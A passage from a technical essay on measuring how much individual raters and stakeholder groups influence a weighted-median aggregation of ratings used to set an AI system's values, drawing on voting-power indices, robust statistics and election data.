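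The proof allows ratings to be unevenly spread over the scale and to depend on each other. For example, if some items are popular with everybody and others with nobody, all the ratings may rise and fall together, but the pivot shares stay the same. The proof does assume that no rater tends to give higher or more extreme ratings than the rest, and that no raters agree with each other more than with the others. If a group can hold exactly half the weight, the index has to count that as enough, to match the lower-value tie rule.

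*An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* (Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem, 2019) reports a matching result for yes/no votes in which voters announce their choices in random order. The pivotal voter is the one whose announcement settles the outcome, whether yes or no. Earlier authors had proved that a voter's probability of being pivotal equals their Shapley-Shubik index if the votes are exchangeable, and that no other distribution of votes guarantees this.

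A pivot share predicted this way is an average over many items, so the actual share in a short list can be quite different. In the panel's earlier example, three of the four items had a single pivotal rater, and A was not the pivotal rater for any of them. If A has a 0.4 chance of being pivotal on each item and the items are independent, A would be pivotal on none of the three about 22% of the time.

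### Expected reach and Owen's formula

Reach can also be broken down into yes/no votes, one at each point on the scale, on whether a value deserves more than that. A's reach on candour runs from 3 to 6, exactly the points where A could have swung the vote. A rater's expected reach is therefore the probability of a swing at each point, added up along the whole scale.

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the ratings are independent and uniform, meaning that every part of the scale is equally likely. At the point *t*, each of the others says yes with probability *p* = 1 − *t*. As *t* moves along the scale, *p* takes every value between 0 and 1 evenly. If *P*ᵢ(*p*) is the probability that rater *i* swings a vote in which the others each say yes with probability *p*, then

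expected reach of *i* = ∫₀¹ *P*ᵢ(*p*) d*p*.

The integral on the right is Guillermo Owen's formula for the Shapley-Shubik index, from his 1972 work on extending yes/no games to probabilities. To see why it holds, consider one particular group of *k* raters. The chance that they all say yes and the other *n* − 1 − *k* all say no is *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives *k*!(*n* − 1 − *k*)!/*n*!, which is the group's coefficient in the Shapley-Shubik index.

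In the panel, A swings the vote with probability 2*s* + 2*s*², B and C each with probability *s* + 2*s*², and D and E each with probability 2*s*², where *s* = *p*(1 − *p*). Over all values of *p*, *s* averages 1/6 and *s*² averages 1/30. A's expected reach is therefore 2/6 + 2/30 = 0.4, while B and C each have 0.233 and D and E each have 0.067. On a scale from 0 to 10, these become 4, 2.33 and 0.67 points.

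| Chance that each other rater says yes | A swings | B or C swings | D or E swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 0.508 | 0.298 | 0.088 |
| 0.9 | 0.196 | 0.106 | 0.016 |

The first row repeats the Penrose-Banzhaf index. When the other raters lean heavily one way, every rater is less likely to swing the vote, and the drop is proportionally largest for the lightest raters. A is 5 times as likely as D to swing the vote when each of the others has a 50% chance of saying yes, and 12 times as likely when that chance is 90%.

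### What happens when the ratings aren't uniform?

The pivot share doesn't change, as long as the ratings stay exchangeable and have no ties. Expected reach does, because it depends on the distances between ratings as well as on their order. These are the panel's figures, in points on a scale from 0 to 10, if the ratings are independent and all follow the same distribution:

| Distribution of each rating | Reach of A | Reach of B or C | Reach of D or E |
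|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 4.00 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| Uniform from 4 to 6 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Peaked at 5, falling steadily to nothing at 0 and 10 | 2.76 | 1.59 | 0.42 |
| Either 0 or 10, with equal chances | 6.25 | 3.75 | 1.25 |

Narrowing the range to a fifth of its length divides every rater's expected reach by five and leaves the proportions unchanged. The peaked distribution slightly favours A, because almost all the raters are on the same side over long stretches near the ends of the scale.

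In the last row, each of the other raters has an even chance of rating above any point between 0 and 10, so expected reach is ten times the Penrose-Banzhaf index. The Shapley-Shubik index gives expected reach when opinions are spread evenly over the scale, and the Penrose-Banzhaf index gives it when raters independently choose one extreme or the other, so neither index is correct for every panel.

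If raters have different distributions, even pivot shares can differ from the index. Kurz's earlier paper *Measuring voting power in convex policy spaces* (2013) has an example with three equally weighted raters on a scale from −1 to 1. The first rater's ratings cluster around the middle, and the other two raters' ratings lean towards the ends. Working out the integrals gives the first rater a pivot share of 0.43 and the others 0.29 each, although the index is 1/3 for all three. The paper gives values of about 0.04 for each rater, which can't be correct pivot probabilities because one of the three raters must be pivotal, so the probabilities must add up to 1.

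### Kurz's two measures of importance

Kurz's two measures, φ and ψ, both equal a rater's share of the total weight under a weighted mean. They are harder to calculate under other rules.

The first, φ, measures how much each rater narrows down the result. Suppose the raters announce their candour ratings in the order A, B, C, D, E. After each announcement, setting all the missing ratings to 0 gives the lowest median still possible, and setting them to 10 gives the highest.

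| Announcement | Medians still possible | Narrowed by |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 to 10 | |
| A says 8 | 0 to 10 | 0 |
| B says 3 | 3 to 8 | 5 |
| C says 6 | 6 to 8 | 3 |
| D says 5 | 6 | 2 |
| E says 9 | 6 | 0 |

A gets no credit in this ordering, since the other four could still have produced any result. A different ordering would give different credits. φ is a rater's credit averaged over all orderings and all combinations of independent, uniform ratings, then divided by the length of the scale. The credits always add up to that length, so the φ values add up to 1.

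The second measure, ψ, is a rater's expected reach when ratings are independent and uniform, divided by the total for all raters so that the values add up to 1. Kurz modelled φ on the Shapley-Shubik index and ψ on the Penrose-Banzhaf index. The two measures can give different values. For a rule that multiplies the first rating, the square of the second and the cube of the third, the three raters' values are 0.243, 0.347 and 0.410 under φ, and 0.222, 0.333 and 0.444 under ψ.

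For a weighted median without ties in the weights, both measures equal the Shapley-Shubik index. Owen's formula shows this for ψ, and the expected reaches already add up to 1, so dividing by their sum doesn't change them. Kurz mentions a known theorem about the Choquet integral that leads to the same conclusion. The Choquet integral extends a yes/no rule to numbers by adding up the rule's decisions at every threshold. For weighted majority voting, this produces the weighted median.

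*Measuring voting power in convex policy spaces* stated the equality for φ without a proof, and Kurz later left it as a conjecture after checking it by computer for every such panel of up to nine agents. It can be proved using the yes/no votes. At any point on the scale, the announcements amount to a vote in random order, and rater *i* narrows the range across that point exactly when *i*'s announcement settles the vote. The probability that *i* settles the vote is *i*'s Shapley-Shubik index at every point, so the average over the whole scale is also that index.

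The same argument works for any exchangeable ratings, because they turn into exchangeable votes at every point. Unlike the result about pivot share, it also works when ratings tie. For other rules, the distribution can matter, as in Kurz and colleagues' example of a rule that multiplies the first rating by the square of the second. With uniform ratings, the first rater's φ is 5/12, but it rises towards 1/2 if all the ratings are the same and close to either end of the scale.

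An appendix to Kurz's paper contradicts the results above, apparently because of a slip. For weights 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, it gives a vector of 12/32 for the first agent and 5/32 for each of the others, and the surrounding text shows that this is meant to be the normalised ψ. But the first agent completes the majority unless they come first or last in the ordering, so their Shapley-Shubik index is 3/5, and the other four agents have 1/10 each. Owen's formula gives the same values, and so does Kurz's own summation formula for ψ when worked through by hand.

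The next example in the appendix has a similar problem. For weights 3, 2, 1 and 1, Kurz reports expected reaches of 1/10, 1/30, 1/15 and 1/15, so the second-heaviest agent would have less influence than either of the two lightest. Kurz introduces these figures with the words "If no error occurred during the computation", but an error seems to have occurred, because these weights produce the same majorities as 2, 1, 1 and 1, for which the appendix correctly finds 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

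### Computing the indices

The definitions involve every possible group of raters, and the number of groups doubles with each added rater. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis, 2026) describes exact computation as intractable in general for this reason. In practice, the best method depends on the number of raters and their weights.

For up to about 20 raters, a computer can check every group, since there are at most about a million. When ties are impossible, Dhar and colleagues offer a shortcut that avoids testing for swings. One counts the groups that include a given rater and hold a majority, divides by 2ⁿ⁻², and subtracts 1 to get the Penrose-Banzhaf index. A belongs to 13 such groups, so A's index is 13/8 − 1 = 0.625. Their version for the Shapley-Shubik index requires a separate count for each group size.

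For larger panels with whole-number weights, it isn't necessary to list the groups. It is enough to know how many groups there are of each size and total weight, and dynamic programming finds those numbers by adding one rater at a time:

1. Leave out the rater whose index is wanted. Start a table with a single entry, for the one group that has no members and no weight.
2. Take the other raters in turn. For a rater with weight *w*, every group already in the table gives rise to a new one with one more member and *w* more weight. Add these to the table.
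3. When all the others are in the table, pick out the entries whose total weight is short of a majority by no more than the left-out rater's weight.
4. Multiply each of those entries by *k*!(*n* − 1 − *k*)!/*n*!, where *k* is the group's size, and add them up. The result is the Shapley-Shubik index. For Penrose-Banzhaf, add up the entries themselves and divide by 2ⁿ⁻¹.

For A, the finished table includes 2 one-member groups with weight 2 and 2 three-member groups with weight 4. Of the 6 pairs, 1 has weight 2, 4 have weight 3 and 1 has weight 4. These 10 groups are the swings found earlier.

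The work for each rater grows roughly with the total weight times the square of the number of raters. A panel of 100 with a total weight of 1,001 needs about 5 million additions per rater, which a laptop can do almost instantly. Raters with equal weights have equal indices, so one calculation for each distinct weight is enough. Converting weights with many decimal places to whole numbers makes the total enormous, which slows the calculation. Rounding them first is faster but can change which groups hold a majority.

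When the table would be too large, one can draw random orderings of the raters, add up the weights in each ordering until they reach half the total, and record the rater whose weight reaches that point. The fraction of orderings in which a rater is recorded estimates that rater's Shapley-Shubik index. With 10,000 orderings, the standard error is about 0.005 for A and 0.0025 for D.

Sampling works less well for panels in which everyone has little influence. In a panel of 1,000 with indices around 0.001, a rater would complete the majority in only about 10 of 10,000 orderings, with a standard error of about 3. Reducing the standard error to 5% of the index takes around 400,000 orderings. A rater who never completes the majority in the sample may still have some influence. Only the earlier test for raters without any power can rule that out, and it also requires dynamic programming.

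### Should a measure of influence ignore opinions?

An organiser can compute every index in this section without knowing any rater's opinions. Some people who study power find this perverse. If A reliably gives the highest or lowest rating on the panel, A will never be pivotal, because no rater has enough weight to reach half alone. An organiser who reads A's index of 0.4 as a forecast will then be badly wrong. *Measuring voting power in convex policy spaces* quotes a description of the field as two camps, one that models what people want and how they negotiate, and another that computes indices for voters with no preferences.

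The usual defence of the indices is that they measure a property of the rule. If C is often pivotal because C tends to hold moderate views, reducing C's weight to compensate would penalise C for being moderate, and the organisers would have to adjust the weight again whenever C changed their mind or the panel moved on to a new topic. To judge whether the weights themselves are fair, one has to ignore who happens to agree with whom. *Measuring voting power in convex policy spaces* does this with a veil of ignorance, which treats all the votes as independent and every combination of them as equally likely.

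That defence works well for pivot shares but much less well for expected reach. If we know only the raters' weights, we have good reason to treat the raters alike in every other respect. This assumption is called exchangeability, and pivot shares require only that and the absence of ties. But knowing nothing else about the raters doesn't show that their ratings are independent or uniform. *Measuring voting power in convex policy spaces* concedes that independence clearly fails in several practical contexts. It considers it more reasonable to assume that yes and no votes are equally likely, because the opposite proposal could always be put to the vote. Similarly, a rating item could be reworded so that 10 means what 0 used to mean. This supports assuming a symmetric distribution, but A's expected reach still ranges from 0.8 to 6.25 across the four distributions in the table, all of which are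 symmetric.

The defence also doesn't make an index a forecast for a particular group of people. Once the ratings are in, the organisers can compare each rater's index with how often that rater was pivotal. Over 200 independent items without ties, an index of 0.4 implies that A should be pivotal on about 80, give or take 7. If A is pivotal on only 30, the weights can't explain the shortfall, so the cause must be how A's ratings relate to everyone else's.

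## Measuring the influence of a stakeholder group

People who worry about influence over an AI system's values usually have a group in mind, such as nurses, people under 30 or the citizens of one country. Its members can disagree. Each keeps their own rating and weight, which the organisers pool with everyone else's. The group's weight share, *g*, is the sum of its members' weight shares.

A group's pivot share is the sum of its members' pivot shares, because each item has at most one pivotal rater. Reach and removal effects can't be summed this way.

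### How far a group can move the result

A group moves the result furthest when all its members give the highest possible rating or all give the lowest. It then acts like a single rater with weight share *g*, so a single rater's limits apply. If the other raters' weights are added up starting from the lowest rating, the upper limit is the rating where the sum reaches 1/2 of the total weight, and the lower limit is the rating where it reaches 1/2 − *g*.

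Since the others hold 1 − *g* of the total, a group with less than half of the weight can put the result anywhere between these two quantiles of their ratings:

(1/2 − *g*)/(1 − *g*) and (1/2)/(1 − *g*).

The *p* quantile is the first rating at which the running total reaches a fraction *p* of the weight. For a group with 30% of the weight, the limits are the 0.286 and 0.714 quantiles. The members can get any result between the limits by all giving that rating.

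A group with more than half of the weight can choose any result on the scale, whatever ratings the others give. Because ties go to the lower value, a group with exactly half of the weight can push the result down to the bottom of the scale, but not above the others' highest rating.

Statisticians know these limits from research on contaminated data, in which a share ε of the measurements comes from an unknown source. *Robust Pareto Set Identification with Contaminated Bandit Feedback* (2022) gives the largest possible shift of the median as ε/(2(1 − ε)) above or below the 0.5 quantile, which yields the same two limits. An attacker who can choose whose ratings to replace can shift the median further, by up to ε. With a tenth of the weight, such an attacker can move the result to the 0.6 quantile of the original ratings by replacing ratings below the median with high ones. A group with fixed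 members and the same weight can move it only to the 0.556 quantile of the others' ratings.

Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, credit Peter Huber's 1964 paper with showing that the median has the smallest possible worst-case shift among rules whose result rises by one point when everyone's rating does. This result is less decisive on a scale with fixed ends. On a scale from 0 to 10, a group with 45% of the weight has a reach of 4.5 points under a weighted mean, whatever the other ratings are. Under a weighted median, its reach is 2.7 points if the other ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but 5.3 points if the standard deviation is 2.

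### Why members' reaches don't add up to the group's

Suppose there are 101 equally weighted raters, 30 of whom are nurses. All the nurses rate an item 5. Of the other 71 raters, 30 say 2, 11 say 5 and 30 say 8. The median is 5, and no nurse can change it alone, because the other 29 still rate the item 5. So each nurse has a reach of 0. But if all the nurses say 0, the median falls to 2, and if they all say 10, it rises to 8, so together they have a reach of 6.

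A group's reach can also be smaller than the sum of its members' reaches. On candour, B alone can move the median between 6 and 8, a reach of 2, and C alone can move it between 5 and 8, a reach of 3. These ranges overlap, and together B and C can move the median only between 5 and 9, a reach of 4.

In a large panel, a rater with weight share *w* has an average reach of about *w*/*f*(*m*), where *f*(*m*) is the density of the ratings at the median *m*, measured as the share of the weight per unit of the scale. This is because the rater's reach spans a stretch of the scale that holds a share *w* of the weight, and such a stretch is about *w*/*f*(*m*) long. Adding this up over a group with weight share *g* gives *g*/*f*(*m*). The table compares that sum with the group's actual reach, both in standard deviations, when all ratings inside and outside the group follow the same normal distribution.

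| Group's weight share | Limits (quantiles of the others) | Group's reach | Sum of members' reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.444 to 0.556 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.286 to 0.714 | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.167 to 0.833 | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| 45% | 0.091 to 0.909 | 2.67 | 1.13 |
| 49% | 0.020 to 0.980 | 4.12 | 1.23 |

The sum is a good approximation only for small groups. As a group grows, its limits move out to where the other ratings are sparse, so each additional member moves them further. Adrover and Ruiz describe the same pattern for a family of estimators that generalise the median. The worst-case shift is roughly proportional to ε when ε is small, and it becomes infinite as ε approaches the estimator's breakdown point. The breakdown point is 1/2 for a median of one item, but only 1/3 for Tukey's median, which picks a single central point for all the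 items at once. Organisers who used Tukey's median to avoid inconsistent items would therefore make it possible for smaller groups to take over.

Allouah and colleagues propose a modified median that caps a group's effect in proportion to its size. The ordinary median minimises the total distance from the ratings. The modified version minimises that distance plus a penalty that grows with the square of the result's distance from zero. Discarding one voter then moves the result by at most a chosen amount *L*, and *F* malicious voters can move it by at most *F* × *L*. The drawback is that the penalty always pulls the result towards zero, or towards whichever neutral point the organisers use in its place.

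### How often does a group supply the pivotal rater?

In a large panel of independent raters, none of whom has much of the weight, the weighted median almost always falls very close to *m*, the median of the distribution that the ratings come from. Consider a short stretch of the scale around *m*, of length δ. If group *k* has weight share *g*ₖ and its members' ratings have density *f*ₖ, then about *g*ₖ*f*ₖ(*m*)δ of the weight in the stretch belongs to that group. The running total reaches half somewhere in the stretch, and the raters there are about equally likely to be in any order. A group's chance of supplying the pivotal rater is therefore its share of the weight in the stretch:

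pivot share of group *k* ≈ *g*ₖ*f*ₖ(*m*) / (*g*₁*f*₁(*m*) + *g*₂*f*₂(*m*) + …).

Suppose two groups each hold half of the weight, and both have normally distributed ratings with a median of 6. The standard deviation is 0.5 in one group and 1 in the other. Their densities at 6 are 0.80 and 0.40, so their pivot shares are 2/3 and 1/3. The more united group is pivotal twice as often because more of its ratings are close to 6. Removing either group would leave the median at 6, so neither has any removal effect.

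Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2012), in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, prove a version of this law. They consider an assembly of delegates with different weights, each of whom has a preferred point on a line, and the assembly chooses the weighted median of these points. As the number of delegates grows, the ratio between the pivot probabilities of delegates *i* and *j* approaches

*w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ(*M*) / (*w*ⱼ*f*ⱼ(*M*)),

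where *M* is the median of every delegate's distribution. The theorem has several conditions:

- The delegates' preferred points are independent.
- All the distributions have the same median, *M*.
- There is a fixed number of types of delegate. Delegates of the same type have the same weight and the same distribution, and no type's share of the assembly shrinks towards zero.
- Each density is positive at *M*, and near *M* it differs from its value there by no more than a constant times the squared distance from *M*.

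The conditions on types rule out cases in which the ratio does not converge as the number of delegates grows. For example, if one delegate has a weight of 1 and all the others have a weight of 2, the lighter delegate has as much power as each of the others when the number of delegates is odd and no power when it is even.

The proof uses the same idea as the short-stretch argument. The chance that the weighted median falls outside a small interval around *M* shrinks exponentially as the assembly grows. Inside the interval the densities are almost constant, so the delegates who fall there are almost equally likely to appear in any order, and each one's chance of being pivotal is close to their Shapley-Shubik index within that smaller set. A 1982 theorem by Abraham Neyman implies that these indices are nearly proportional to the weights. A delegate's chance of falling inside the interval is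 proportional to their density at *M*, so their overall chance of being pivotal is nearly proportional to their weight times that density.

Kurz, Maaser and Napel model countries, each with a delegate at the position of its median voter. If all voters are independent, a country with four times as many voters as another has a median with half the standard deviation, so its delegate has twice the density at *M*. From this they derive a square-root rule for the delegates' weights, a rule they call fragile in the published version, *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (2017). But the theorem doesn't depend on where the delegates' positions come from, so we can also treat the delegates as individual raters and each type as a stakeholder group. The group's pivot share is then the sum of its members' probabilities of being pivotal.

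The theorem covers the two groups with a median of 6, but not groups with different medians. The argument about the short stretch still seems sound for those groups, though it isn't a proof.

A related result doesn't require a common median, because it concerns the whole distribution of ratings, not the chance that one person is pivotal. If every member of group *k* raises their rating by a small amount, the overall median rises by that amount times *g*ₖ*f*ₖ(*m*)/*f*(*m*), which is the group's pivot share. With a pivot share of 1/3, for example, the median rises by about a third of the increase. *Unconditional Quantile Partial Effects via Conditional Quantile Regression* (2023) traces the general form of this rule to a 2009 paper by Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux. They showed that the effect of a small change on an overall quantile is an average of its effects in the subgroups, weighted by how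 much of each subgroup lies at that quantile.

### Does a minority count under a median?

Suppose a majority with 70% of the weight gives an item a mean rating of 7, and a minority with 30% gives it a mean rating of 3. Each group's ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The median is about 6.43. Hardly anyone in the minority gives a rating near 6.43, so the minority's pivot share is about 0.14%.

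If the minority left, the median would rise from 6.43 to 7. The minority can only move the median between the 0.286 and 0.714 quantiles of the majority's ratings, which are 6.43 and 7.57, so it has already pulled the median down as far as it can. Even if everyone in the minority gave a rating of 0, the median would still be 6.43.

The next table keeps the majority where it is and moves the minority.

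| Minority's average rating | Median | Minority's pivot share | Effect of removing the minority | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7.00 | 30% | 0 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 6.71 | 26% | +0.29 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 6.51 | 13% | +0.49 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 6.43 | 0.14% | +0.57 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 6.43 | under 0.001% | +0.57 | 5.2 |

As the minority moves away from the majority, its pivot share falls sharply while its removal effect grows and then levels off. A minority with an average of 3 lowers the result by more than half a point, but an auditor who reported only pivot shares would conclude that it has almost no influence. The tiny pivot share does correctly show that small changes in the minority's ratings would make almost no difference, because the median depends on which side of it the minority is on, but not on how far away.

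A minority can shift the median only when members of the majority disagree with each other, and its influence grows in proportion to that disagreement. If the whole majority said exactly 7, the median would be 7 whatever the minority said. If the majority's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the minority would lower the median by about 1.1 points. Feffer and colleagues found that the majority wins every dispute under an item-by-item median, but they assumed that everyone within a group has the same preferences, which rules out this influence.

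The charge is therefore correct for a majority that agrees on an item and overstated for one that is divided. Feffer and colleagues also use a different measure, the share of disputed choices that go the minority's way. A shift of 0.57 might change none of the system's choices, or many if the system acts on whether the number is above 6.5. In either case, people who think an item deserves a 1 have no more effect than people who think it deserves a 3. This is a loss if their ratings reflect how badly the behaviour would hurt them, but it also means they can't gain by exaggerating.

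### What a minority gets under other rules

Under a weighted mean, the minority with an average of 3 lowers the result from 7 to 5.8, about twice as much as under the median. The mean is also the sum of the groups' contributions, 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 from the majority and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 from the minority. *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (2026) gives this as a reason to combine the priorities of stakeholder groups linearly when scoring AI systems. It also claims that no stakeholder can dominate unless the weights explicitly give it more authority. But a group's influence at a given weight still depends on how extreme its ratings are. If the whole minority gave ratings of 0, the mean would fall to 4.9.

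Feffer and colleagues discuss random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and uses that person's preferences for everything. The 30% minority would then decide 30% of the time, and nobody would have a reason to lie. In the example, the average result over many draws would be 5.8, the same as the mean. But each specification would come from a single person, and economists who have studied the method object that it leaves too much to chance.

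A third option is to add fixed ratings to the median. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) does this for experts' probability estimates. The fixed ratings are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and together they have about as much weight as the experts. On a scale from 0 to 10, if 30% of the raters' weight is on 0 and 70% is on 10, the result is 7, whereas the ordinary median is 10. With the normally distributed groups, the result is about 5.96 instead of 6.43. This rule gives the minority more influence than the ordinary median does, but the result would still be about 5.96 if the minority's average were 1 instead of 3.

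### Groups that overlap

One person can be young, rural and a nurse, so an audit that reports the effect of removing each of these groups counts some people more than once. Even when two groups share no members, the effect of removing both can differ from the sum of their separate effects, as it does for B and C on candour.

Suppose 95 equally weighted raters give these ratings:

| Raters | Number | Ratings |
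|---|---|---|
| Young and rural | 20 | All say 2 |
| Young and urban | 10 | All say 4 |
| Older and rural | 20 | All say 5 |
| Older and urban | 45 | 15 say 6, 10 say 7, 20 say 8 |

The median is 5. It would be 6 without the 30 young raters and 7 without the 40 rural raters, so the removal effects are +1 and +2. Removing everyone who is young or rural also gives 7, so the combined effect is +2, less than the +3 sum of the separate effects.

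An auditor could remove the groups one after the other and credit each with the additional change its removal causes, but the credits would depend on the order. Removing the young raters first gives each group a credit of +1. Removing the rural raters first gives them the whole +2 and the young raters nothing.

A Shapley division averages each group's credit over all possible orders in which the groups can leave the panel. The young raters get (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 and the rural raters get (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. The Shapley-Shubik index uses the same kind of average, but over the orders in which raters can join a coalition. The Shapley division also has the three properties that Kurz requires of any measure of importance, adapted to removal effects. The credits add up to the combined effect, groups that make the same difference in every situation get the same credit, and a group that never makes a difference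 gets none.

The calculation requires one median for every combination of groups. With 10 groups, that is 1,024 medians per item, which is easy for a computer. As with individual removal effects, the auditor should average both the signed credits and their absolute values.

The credits no longer depend on the order, but they do depend on how the auditor draws the groups. If the auditor treats the young rural, young urban and older rural raters as three separate groups, the Shapley division gives them 0.83, 0.33 and 0.83. These also add up to 2, and young rural raters account for most of the young raters' effect. But the auditor can't add 0.83 and 0.33 to find the credit for all young raters, because the result, 1.17, is more than twice the 0.5 they got as one group. The appropriate figure depends on whether the audit is about young people as a whole or about the particular mix of people on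 the panel, and the auditor should choose the groups before seeing the results.

If every rater belongs to at least one group, removing all the groups leaves no ratings to take a median of. In the example, this would happen if the auditor added urban raters as a third group. One solution is to choose a starting value for the empty panel, such as the AI system's current setting for the item. The credits then add up to the difference between that value and the panel's median, so a group's credit can depend on the starting value.

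## How correlation among raters changes the measurements

Panel members rarely form their opinions independently, because they may share a profession, a set of instructions or a society. Their ratings therefore tend to rise and fall together across items. An auditor computing reach or removal effects from completed ratings doesn't need to correct for this, because the calculation uses the ratings as they are. Correlation matters when the auditor makes predictions from the weights or decides whose influence a measurement describes.

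Correlation that all raters share equally reduces everyone's reach but leaves their pivot shares unchanged. Correlation within a bloc shifts influence among raters, including those outside the bloc.

### When all the ratings rise and fall together

Suppose each rating has a common part, which is the same for every rater on an item, and an individual part:

*x*ᵢ = *m* + *s*(√*r* · *c* + √(1 − *r*) · *e*ᵢ).

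Here *m* is the average rating and *s* is the standard deviation of a rater's ratings across items. Each item has one random draw *c*, shared by all raters, so an item with a high *c* is popular with the whole panel. Each rater also has a separate random draw *e*ᵢ for each item. All the draws are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the *e*ᵢ all follow the same distribution. The correlation between any two raters is then *r*.

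The common part adds the same amount to every rating on an item, so it can't change their order or which rater is pivotal. The ratings are still exchangeable, and A's predicted pivot share on the five-person panel stays at 0.4 for any *r* below 1.

Reach depends on the gaps between the ratings of an item, and only the individual parts of the ratings create gaps. The standard deviation of these parts is *s*√(1 − *r*), so correlation multiplies each rater's reach, the reach of groups, and removal effects by √(1 − *r*). If *r* rises from 0 to 0.5, all three fall by 29%.

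This calculation keeps the total spread *s* fixed, so a larger common part means smaller individual differences. Correlation can also rise because the organisers add items that nearly everyone likes or nearly everyone dislikes. In that case, reach stays the same if the raters disagree about the new items as much as they did about the others.

The table covers a panel of 101 equally weighted raters with normally distributed ratings. The last column is for someone outside the panel whose opinions follow the same formula.

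| Correlation between raters | Each rater's pivot share | Each rater's expected reach, in standard deviations | Rater's correlation with the result | Outsider's correlation with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0250 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.0237 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.0099 | 0.0177 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.0099 | 0.0079 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

### Why correlation with the result is a misleading measure

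How closely a rater's ratings track the panel's results is a poor measure of influence. In the table, this measure rises from 0.08 to 0.71 as *r* goes from 0 to 0.5, while the rater's reach falls. An outsider with no weight gets almost the same score. The rater and the outsider both track the results because the common part moves both the median and their own opinions.

*The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) defines a voter's power as the effect of changing one vote while all the other votes stay the same. This definition avoids this mistake because any information a vote carries about how other people voted doesn't count as power. Reach applies the same principle to ratings.

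Some statisticians use correlation to measure importance, though for a different purpose. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, study composite indicators, which are indexes such as the Human Development Index that average several variables. In one of their examples, a university dean scores staff by the plain average of three standardised variables: publications, teaching and administration. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. The squared correlation with the average is 0.66 for both teaching and administration, and 0.23 for publications. Paruolo and colleagues conclude that teaching is about three times as important as publications, despite the equal weights.

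That figure helps staff see what the index mostly reflects. A colleague's teaching score predicts the average fairly well because it also helps predict the administration score. But an extra point for publications raises the average as much as an extra point for teaching. If the three variables were three raters, the squared correlation would count changes caused by the administration rater as the teaching rater's influence.

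### What elections show about shared swings

The Penrose-Banzhaf index assumes that voters decide by independent coin tosses. If *n* voters did that, the share voting yes would have a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*, so large electorates would almost always split nearly evenly. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this prediction on each state's results in the US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. They fitted a curve in which the distance from an even split is proportional to *n* raised to some power. The power would be −0.5 if voters tossed coins independently, but the best fit was −0.16.

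The pattern was similar for US state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national elections. All the fitted powers were closer to 0 than to −0.5, and the researchers summarise the decline as a power of roughly −0.1. Larger electorates had slightly closer results, but not nearly as close as the index requires.

Gelman and colleagues used a simulation to trace the failure to correlation. For each election year, they shifted the votes in all 435 congressional districts so that the national result was a tie, then randomly grouped the districts into imaginary states. This removed the national, regional and state swings, and the fitted power became −0.494, almost exactly the value expected from coin tosses.

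The same thing happens on a panel. A yes/no vote among the raters decides whether the median is above a fixed point, and shared swings often make that vote lopsided. Take the 101 raters and a point at *m*, where each rater has an even chance of voting yes. With independent ratings, a rater has a 0.080 chance of being able to change the result. A correlation of 0.1 reduces that chance to 0.028, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 0.0099. The last figure equals the Shapley-Shubik index, because at *r* = 0.5 the common part makes every level of support for yes between 0 and 100% equally likely.

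So a correlation of 0.5 cuts the chance of a swing at *m* by almost 90% but cuts expected reach by only 29%. The variation that raters share moves the median elsewhere on the scale, where a single rater can still change it. If the AI system acts on the candour rating itself, correlation reduces a rater's effect moderately. If the system's behaviour depends only on whether the median is above 5, correlation can make it much rarer for a single rater to affect that behaviour.

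The election results therefore count against the coin-toss model, but not against using the Shapley-Shubik index to predict pivot shares. Gelman and colleagues didn't test that index, which they classify as a measure of bargaining power. Their data also come from two-party elections, so they can't show how large the shared swings would be on a panel that rates AI behaviour.

*Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, a paper with a deliberately similar title, came to the opposite conclusion about the indices. In its experiment, subjects with blocks of votes of different sizes bargained in supervised online chat rooms. Two standard indices matched the subjects' measured power, while other indices and the plain vote shares did not. The two findings are compatible because the chat rooms were meant to remove political forces other than vote trading, and shared opinions are one such force in a real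 electorate. Raters who fill in a survey separately don't trade votes, so the experiment is weak evidence about panels.

### When four of nine raters always agree

Suppose nine equally weighted raters give independent, uniform ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. On a second panel, used for comparison, four of the nine always give the same rating as each other, while the other five remain independent.

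| | All nine independent | Four always agree |
|---|---|---|
| Joint pivot share of the four | 0.444 | 0.667 |
| Joint expected reach of the four | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Average size of the change if all four leave | 0.095 | 0.238 |
| Expected reach of one of the four, with the other three fixed | 0.111 | 0.095 |
| Pivot share of each of the other five | 0.111 | 0.067 |

The bloc's joint pivot share, the probability that it supplies the median, is 4/6. The other five ratings divide the scale into six intervals, and the bloc's rating is equally likely to fall in any of them. If it falls in one of the four middle intervals, it is the median. If it falls below all five ratings, the lowest of the five is the median, and if it falls above them, the highest is.

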